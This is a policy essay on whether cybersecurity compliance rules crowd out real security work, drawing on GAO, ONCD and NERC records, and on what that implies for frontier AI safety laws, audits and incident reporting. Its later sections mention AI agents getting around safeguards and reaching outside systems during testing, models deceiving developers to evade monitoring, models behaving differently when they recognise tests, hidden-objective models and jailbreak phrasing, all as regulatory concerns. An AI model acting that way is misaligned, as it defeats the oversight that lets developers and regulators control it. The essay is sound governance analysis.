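Compliance can take many hours without displacing security work. A firm may hire extra people to do it, and some of the hours go to security tasks that the rules require, such as installing updates by a deadline.

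### What industry bodies say about time

In August 2023 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked for comments on overlapping security rules. Its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses, many from associations, which together represented more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organisations.

The best-known figure comes from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, which wrote that many heads of security and other senior security staff reported spending from 30 to more than 50 per cent of their time on regulatory compliance. Marsh McLennan, the insurance broker Marsh's parent company, wrote that "by some estimates" large multinational companies may spend up to 40 per cent of their cybersecurity budget on submitting compliance reports. The 40 per cent is an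 upper limit, so the typical share could be much lower.

GAO heard similar complaints from 12 industry representatives in May 2025. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), "a few" of them (two to four, by GAO's definition) said compliance took upwards of 50 per cent of their staff's time. A few also said security experts often had to stop looking for threats to complete compliance tasks. One said as many as seven auditors could ask an organisation for the same information. Seven more representatives, each from a different sector, gave broadly the same account that September, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026).

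These are all self-reports from people who want fewer or simpler rules, and none includes time records. The financial council's figure is also for senior staff, who deal with regulators more than their colleagues do. For example, if a bank has 50 security staff, and two leaders spend half their time on compliance while the other 48 spend a tenth of theirs, compliance takes less than 12 per cent of the team's time.

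The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) told ONCD that duplicate requirements "could divert resources from maintaining security". NERC writes and enforces security standards for the power grid, so it has less reason to exaggerate the problem, but it was describing a risk it had not measured. ONCD lists harm to security among its key findings, but states that its summaries of the responses do not represent its own views.

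### How much the rules overlap

Overlap between regulations is easier to measure than the hours companies spend on compliance. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) identifies 117 federal regulations from 37 agencies that place cybersecurity requirements on private companies. Eighty of them require companies to report to the government: 48 require reports on incidents, 52 on security plans or other technical information, and 25 on audits or assessments, with some requiring more than one kind. In financial services, 15 of 19 regulations require companies to report incidents.

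GAO calls these duties "potentially duplicative" because it compared types of report and did not check whether any company had sent the same information twice. Cybersecurity is often a minor part of a regulation, and no company is subject to all 117 regulations. In the May 2025 discussions, one participant counted 13 regulations in their sector and another counted one. But GAO's total leaves out state laws. An insurance group told ONCD that at least 25 states had passed 43 cybersecurity laws in 2022.

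Regulators could reduce the duplication without weakening any control. They could harmonise their rules by agreeing on common requirements, such as which forms of multi-factor login are acceptable. They could also adopt reciprocity, in which one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has met a requirement. Without reciprocity, several regulators can each check the same login system under identical rules. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, complained that NERC would not accept compliance with another standard even if that standard was more demanding.

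Duplicate incident reporting is probably the most harmful kind of duplication, because the reports fall due while staff are dealing with an attack. One participant in GAO's September panel said their sector already had to report incidents to its regulator within an hour, and that CIRCIA would add another report within 72 hours. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

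Earlier efforts have made little progress. GAO found that a forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024 and that, as of May 2026, Homeland Security had not reported what it had done about eight recommendations from 2023. *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes another GAO report, which collected complaints from three sectors about conflicting and redundant rules. These complaints add to the existing testimony but do not measure how much time is lost.

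Software may reduce the problem sooner than regulators do. Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argue that AI tools can take over much of the duplicative work, so harmonisation matters less than it used to. If they are right, staff will spend less time on compliance. But the same tools would make it easier to write a convincing account of a control that does not work, so assessors would have to rely less on documents.

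### What the 2026 US strategy promises

The US government has largely accepted the industry's complaint. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on 6 March, warns against reducing cyber defence to "a costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response". It promises to streamline regulations, reduce compliance burdens and "address liability".

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) describes this as one of the clearest departures from President Biden's 2023 strategy, which had called for more privacy and cybersecurity laws. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six parts mirrors earlier government policy. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Biden's officials also wanted to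 merge overlapping rules but wanted to add new ones.

Merging duplicate reports and removing security requirements would both reduce compliance burdens, but their effects on security would be very different. The administration had published no implementation plan by July 2026, according to GAO, so it was not yet clear how it would balance the two. The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments that month left the security requirements in place but removed a check on whether contractors met them.

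### When a rule wins the budget

The argument against displacement is that many firms would spend little on security if nobody required it, so a rule can increase the time and money they put into it.

A few participants in GAO's 2025 discussions also said that before federal rules existed, it was hard to get executives to invest in cybersecurity. An equally small number reported losing half their staff's time to compliance. The comments about investment carry some extra weight because the panels were mostly critical of the rules, although security managers also have an interest in rules that force executives to fund them.

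Some of the industry's requests to ONCD also suggest that companies think rules work. The financial council wanted higher standards for the outside companies that banks depend on. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electricity companies, complained that equipment makers did not face the same rules as its members, who had little power to make the manufacturers improve. Firms would gain less from such rules if the rules produced only paperwork, though firms would also like someone else to pay for checking their suppliers.

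The same rule can displace security work at one company and create it at another. Suppose its paperwork takes three people working full time. A company with ten security staff and a fixed budget has seven left for other security work. A company that had no security staff and hires five because of the rule now has two for that work. Testimony to ONCD and GAO is more likely to come from companies like the first, because a company with no security staff has nobody who could testify.

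To settle the question, researchers would need to compare how spending changed after a rule at firms it covered and at similar firms it did not. ONCD and GAO collected opinions instead. The closest substitutes are measures of work done, such as the newer server software in California after its notification law and the faster patching at federal agencies after CISA's first directive. Both rules probably increased one kind of security work, but nobody recorded what staff stopped doing to make time for it. Among hospitals, compulsory investment seems to have done less good than voluntary investment, but it may still have been better than none.

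### Whether the money goes to the wrong controls

The American Chemistry Council told ONCD that fragmented rules lead companies to divert resources from managing risk to "potentially less effective compliance-driven activities". The Aerospace Industries Association gave a more specific reason to expect waste, saying that most security frameworks are written for office computers and fit industrial equipment badly. Pipeline operators had made the same objection to TSA's first order. A group of defence contractors warned that if compliance costs too much, companies may accept the risk and leave gaps.

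These mechanisms are plausible, but the respondents did not show that a company had cut a better control to pay for a worse one. Thaw's interviews about the shift to encryption come closer to showing this, but they are still testimony, and they concerned notification laws rather than a list of required controls.

Deciding which controls are the wrong ones is also difficult. A rule requiring multi-factor login, for example, would look wasteful by Marsh's figures but sensible by Microsoft's.

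### Power companies with nothing critical to protect

The best-documented case of possible avoidance comes from the early Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American power grid. Under the first standard, CIP-002, each company used its own risk assessment to list its critical assets, meaning facilities whose loss or damage would affect the grid's reliability. It then listed its critical cyber assets, the computer systems associated with those facilities. Most of the other security requirements applied only to these systems, so a company that listed none avoided most of the work.

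NERC surveyed companies on their lists of critical assets for the second half of 2008, before it began auditing them. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, reported that only 31 per cent of the companies had identified a critical asset and only 23 per cent a critical cyber asset. The figure for critical assets was 29 per cent among owners and operators of power stations and just under 63 per cent among owners of transmission lines.

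The overall result did not surprise Assante, because most of the smaller companies owned nothing of the highest importance. He was more concerned about the power stations and transmission lines, and announced a review of companies that had listed nothing. He thought some had started by assuming that none of their assets were critical and then added a few. He suggested they instead treat every asset as critical until they could rule it out.

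Control Global's *The electric utility industry needs to address all of their critical assets* (2009), a blog post from the same week, calls the letter "a scathing indictment" of the industry. The letter is milder. It accuses no one of deliberate evasion and offers an innocent explanation. Engineers design the grid to keep working after the worst single failure, so each facility may look dispensable on its own. But an attacker could disable or misuse the same equipment at many substations at once. In *Testimony of Michael J. Assante* (2009), Assante told Congress that much of the information about such threats was classified, so the companies had limited access to it.

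But companies also had a financial reason to keep their lists short, so the survey results could reflect either this motive or honest error. A better test would be to have an outside engineer classify a sample of the same facilities, or to count the critical assets added to the lists after audits began by companies that had built nothing new.

A more serious accusation is that some utilities removed network connections to escape the rules. The early standards covered a computer system only if it had certain kinds of network or dial-up connection, so removing the connection could have exempted it. Assante's letter does not mention such removals, and his survey did not count connections. About a quarter of the companies with a critical asset listed no critical cyber asset, but their equipment may never have had a qualifying connection.

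Removing a connection can make a system harder to attack remotely, which is why CISA's latest directive rewards agencies for doing so. But the standard may then no longer cover the system at all, so nobody would be required to control who can log in to it or plug a laptop into it.

NERC first tried to make honest reporting less burdensome. In a December bulletin, NERC (2009) said it would count compliance deadlines from 1 April 2010 for any critical assets companies identified before then, so identifying an asset early would not bring an earlier deadline. In February 2011 it proposed replacing companies' own risk assessments with fixed "bright-line" criteria. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves the standards, questioned NERC about the plan in *Proposed Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards, Version 4* (2011), and NERC (2011) sent its first answers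 in May. Fixed criteria make it harder for a company to leave out an important asset by judging it unimportant, but the company can also see exactly how to stay below the thresholds.

Avoidance is therefore the only one of the three claims with direct evidence beyond testimony, and that evidence supports only part of the claim. NERC's counts make it likely that companies left important assets off their lists, but not that they did so deliberately or rebuilt their networks to escape the rules. On lost staff time, GAO's count shows that many reporting duties overlap, but not how many hours they take from security. On misdirected money, the FISMA report card shows that agencies could earn points for documents, but there is no record of which controls they gave up to earn them.

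## What this implies for AI safety obligations

In 2008, power companies decided which of their own facilities the security standards covered. The first laws on advanced AI give developers a similar choice, because each developer writes the safety plan that the law requires it to follow.

California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, which share much of their wording. They apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human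 oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

### Duties and promises as of late 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, and report serious incidents.

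The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state brought it into line with California's law in March 2026, after Governor Hochul complained that the original lacked "adequate specificity". Illinois went further that July with SB 315, the only one of the three laws to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

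The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice that details these duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
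| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail", from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, under the code |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

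California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate the people who audit AI systems but do not require anyone to have an audit.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings. In June, the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to review models before release (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). In October, he announced a federal task force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities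 around the start of February 2027.

The table classifies the main duties and matches each with the failure in the security record that it most resembles.

| Duty | Kind of rule | Similar failure in security | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety framework | Process requirement | FISMA's accreditation files | Penalty for breaking the framework |
| Publish a report with each new model | Process requirement | Point-in-time PCI DSS certificates | New report after a substantial change |
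| Summarise risks from internal use | Self-assessment | Defence contractors' perfect scores | Ban on false statements; whistleblower protection |
| Report serious incidents | Disclosure | UK operators' unreported intrusions | Fourth reporting category, for deceptive models |
| Have a yearly audit (Illinois) | Outside check on a process requirement | Assessors whom the assessed firm chooses and pays | Fee cannot depend on the result |
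| Maintain adequate cybersecurity (EU) | Outcome-based requirement | Undefined terms in the UK framework | Code makes developers name the attackers they defend against |
| Register before selling audits (California) | Narrow mandate | SOC 2 auditors of unknown quality | Removal from the register |
| Keep the accord's promises | Voluntary commitment | Audit findings that OPM ignored | Board committee; no legal penalty |

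### Frameworks graded as documents

None of the three states sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must reach. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every major model for four weeks before release, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release a model after one week of outside testing, only the first has broken the law.

A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less. It can also weaken an existing promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning rules predicts that firms will be cautious in this way when they must act on whatever they write down.

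The laws improve on the FISMA of 2002 in one respect, since a developer that ignores its own plan can be fined. But the fine of $1 million is small. It is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large, and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion.

New York has the best protection against vague frameworks. Its law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. The department could use that power to require commitments that an outsider can check, such as a minimum testing period.

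### Audits that the developer buys

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift away from self-reported compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but it prohibits the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit and describe the evidence they examined, and the lead auditor must sign it.

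The developer must also publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Anyone could then check whether several reports share the same conclusions word for word, which customers can rarely do with SOC 2 reports.

These rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. The threat of being replaced may be stronger here than under PCI DSS, because auditors have so few clients. An auditor that works for two developers would lose about half its income from these audits if one of them left. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that produces a bad report and assigns nobody to repeat the audit. State officials are entitled only to a redacted report, so they would struggle to check the audit themselves.

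Illinois could remove most of this conflict of interest cheaply. The act already charges large developers for administering it, and the state could use the same charge to hire the auditors.

The auditor's task is also limited to reporting whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act, which mostly means whether the developer published the right documents and followed its own framework. As with SOC 2, a company can pass an audit of controls it designed itself.

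Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. California has no audit requirement, but it has written rules for auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence rules, presumably because their profession has its own.

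The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An organisation may charge market-rate fees to the developers it assesses. It can lose its designation for a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity. In a comment, the news service MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements. If Illinois accepted only auditors that California had approved, the two laws would combine Illinois's audit requirement with California's system for approving auditors.

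The White House accord is weaker than either. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Fortune (2023) noted the same gap in the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden administration three years earlier. However, the accord has the auditor check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a better question than the one in the Illinois act. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contains that wording and a concession that it may make sense to turn the promises into law.

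### Reports that nobody checks and incidents that nobody reports

Every three months, large developers must normally send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is useful because a model can cause harm before its release. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so the states receive something similar to the self-assessments that contractors sent the Pentagon for eight years.

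All three states forbid materially false statements about these risks, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Prosecutors would usually need an insider to tell them that a summary was false. California and Illinois protect insiders from retaliation, but mainly those whose job is to deal with serious incidents. Unlike the False Claims Act, neither state's law gives whistleblowers a share of the penalty.

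The incident rules have a larger gap. The three states count four things as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

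The fourth category does not apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception. Under the first category, a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of its model's weights if nobody was hurt. Britain's reporting rules for essential services have a similar weakness.

The same gap affects the incidents of 2026. MLex reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and accessed outside computer systems. OpenAI disclosed this and called it a "warning shot". If nobody is hurt, a developer would have to report a similar event only if it fits the fourth category. Lawyers could argue for months about whether it does, and a short reporting deadline doesn't help if the most informative events fall outside the definition.

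### Tests of systems that keep changing

Like a PCI DSS certificate, an AI developer's report covers a single point in time, around the model's release. The developer can later give the model new tools, change its instructions or adjust the filters around it. The states require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

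The quarterly summaries help a little because they are more frequent than a yearly audit. The accord's promise to monitor models "during training and deployment" would help more if anyone outside the company saw the results. Regulators could also require new tests after certain changes, such as giving a model access to the open internet.

### Proposals that draw on security practice

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels, each according to the kind of attacker a developer must be able to withstand.

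| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

This requirement is outcome-based and clearer than "adequate" cybersecurity. The regulator sets the level according to how much damage a stolen model could do, much as overseers choose a profile under the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework. The report also lists measures for each level, so developers know where to start. Verification is harder because, although hired testers can imitate a criminal gang, few could imitate a major intelligence service.

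*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from audits over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could tell from an audit's level how much it could have detected, which they cannot tell from a PCI DSS certificate.

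*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that such access matters. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The experiment used only one planted flaw, which is a small sample. Still, the same kind of test exposed the weak PCI DSS scanners, and regulators could use it to check AI auditors before approving them.

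Some advocates would place outside evaluators permanently inside each AI developer. American nuclear regulators already keep resident inspectors at power plants. An embedded evaluator sees changes as they happen and can notice when staff ignore a warning, which a yearly visitor would probably miss. Evaluators could come to depend on their hosts for access and goodwill, so an outside body should employ them and move them between companies.

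*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory incident reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. The mandatory reports could include near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage. The state laws already let the public report critical incidents, but few people outside a laboratory will see what happens inside it.

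### A narrow mandate for AI

CISA's KEV catalog suggests another kind of rule, which no government has yet tried on AI developers. An AI version would list specific safety failures that have happened in practice and order every developer to fix them by a deadline. An entry would have to meet three conditions adapted from the catalog:

1. The failure has an identifier and a test that others can repeat.
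2. There is reliable evidence that it has occurred in real use, or that it has affected someone outside the developer.
3. There is a clear remedy, even if the remedy is to switch something off.

A government testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would keep the list and run the tests. These three invented entries show how it might work.

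| Failure on the list | How the testing body verifies the repair | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a supposedly sealed test environment can reach outside computers | An inspector runs a harmless program inside that tries to contact the testing body's server | Stop affected tests at once; repair within 3 days; search the logs for earlier escapes |
| A known form of words makes a public model give detailed help with a weapon | The testing body tries it 300 times on the live product | 3 days if anyone can use the model; 14 days if only vetted customers can |
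| One employee can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval | An inspector tries to do so using an ordinary staff account | 14 days |

If the body listed the first failure on 1 March, every developer would have to stop the affected tests that day and pass the inspector's check by 4 March. Writing a policy would not satisfy the order. The log search would serve the same purpose as the forensic check in CISA's latest directive.

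In the second entry, 300 failed attempts would give the testing body 95 per cent confidence that the method works less than 1 per cent of the time. But a user might succeed by changing a few words, much as new malware gets past antivirus software. The order would block the known method and perhaps a few similar ones, but it would help least against dangers that nobody has yet seen. The list would also have to be confidential, since a public entry would show people how to misuse the model. Keeping it confidential should be practical because there are so few developers.

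### Where the comparison fails

Security regulators could require basic controls such as hardening and patching. Ordinary security rules like these also suit the first and third entries above, which concern the same sort of problem. But there is no established equivalent of a patch for a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The developer can retrain the model, but may be unable to show that retraining removed the goal rather than making it harder to detect. Until developers know how to fix such a model, regulators can require tests or restrict its use, but cannot require a fix.

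The worst harms may also leave no usable record of failures. Suppose six developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, a risk that few people would accept. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would still be about 21 per cent. That clean record would look like evidence that the rules worked, and a single catastrophe might do more damage than any later improvement could make up for. Security regulators, by contrast, have thousands of small breaches to learn from, even if they record them badly.

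An AI model, unlike a firewall, may be able to tell when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. Target's staff could also have behaved better during an inspection, but its assessor did not have to consider whether the tills would behave differently too. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves in real use. Evaluators need realistic tests, records of how the model behaves in real use, and ways to examine its internal workings.

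Other differences make AI easier to supervise. CMMC ran short of assessors because it covered so many firms, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Five full-time evaluators at each would be 30 people, less than a twentieth of the number of CMMC assessors. Qualified evaluators are scarce and developers also want to hire them, but governments could afford to pay them well. Expert judgement is realistic for a handful of companies, even though it is hard to supply to hundreds of public bodies under the UK framework.

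The incidents of 2026 also provide some data on how agents get around particular safeguards and whether staff notice, which is enough to start a list like the one above. Companies disclosed most of these incidents voluntarily, so the data do not show how common such events are.

### Whether to require imperfect audits

Some opponents of early audit rules think the comparison with established auditing is misleading because there are no settled standards to audit against. Citizen Portal reports that a California Chamber of Commerce witness at a hearing on AB 1405 called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an early draft, records a milder concern. The Business Software Alliance, a trade body, said that auditing was still developing and was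 expensive. Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits.

In cybersecurity, both FISMA accreditations and PCI DSS certificates could give false reassurance. A certificate for a frontier AI model could do more harm, because governments might rely on it to allow wider use of a dangerous model.

Supporters reply that waiting leaves developers to judge themselves. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, compared AI audits with audited financial statements and called the bill "a good first step", according to Citizen Portal. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, argues that the state had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks.

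Supporters of AI audits have the better case, provided the audits can improve. GovAssure's reviewers and OPM's auditors both found real problems, even though they worked under imperfect regimes. Standards for auditing AI are also unlikely to develop if nobody performs audits. Regulators would learn most by repeating some audits and by planting flaws to see whether auditors find them.

An imperfect audit becomes dangerous when it replaces other protections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes an early draft of SB 813 that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is not the bill the state enacted, would have protected developers from liability if they published a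 safety protocol and a transparency report, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under either bill, a developer could have escaped liability because of a certificate or document that nobody had shown to reduce harm. California dropped the immunity, and under the final law a court hearing a claim for harm can consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive.
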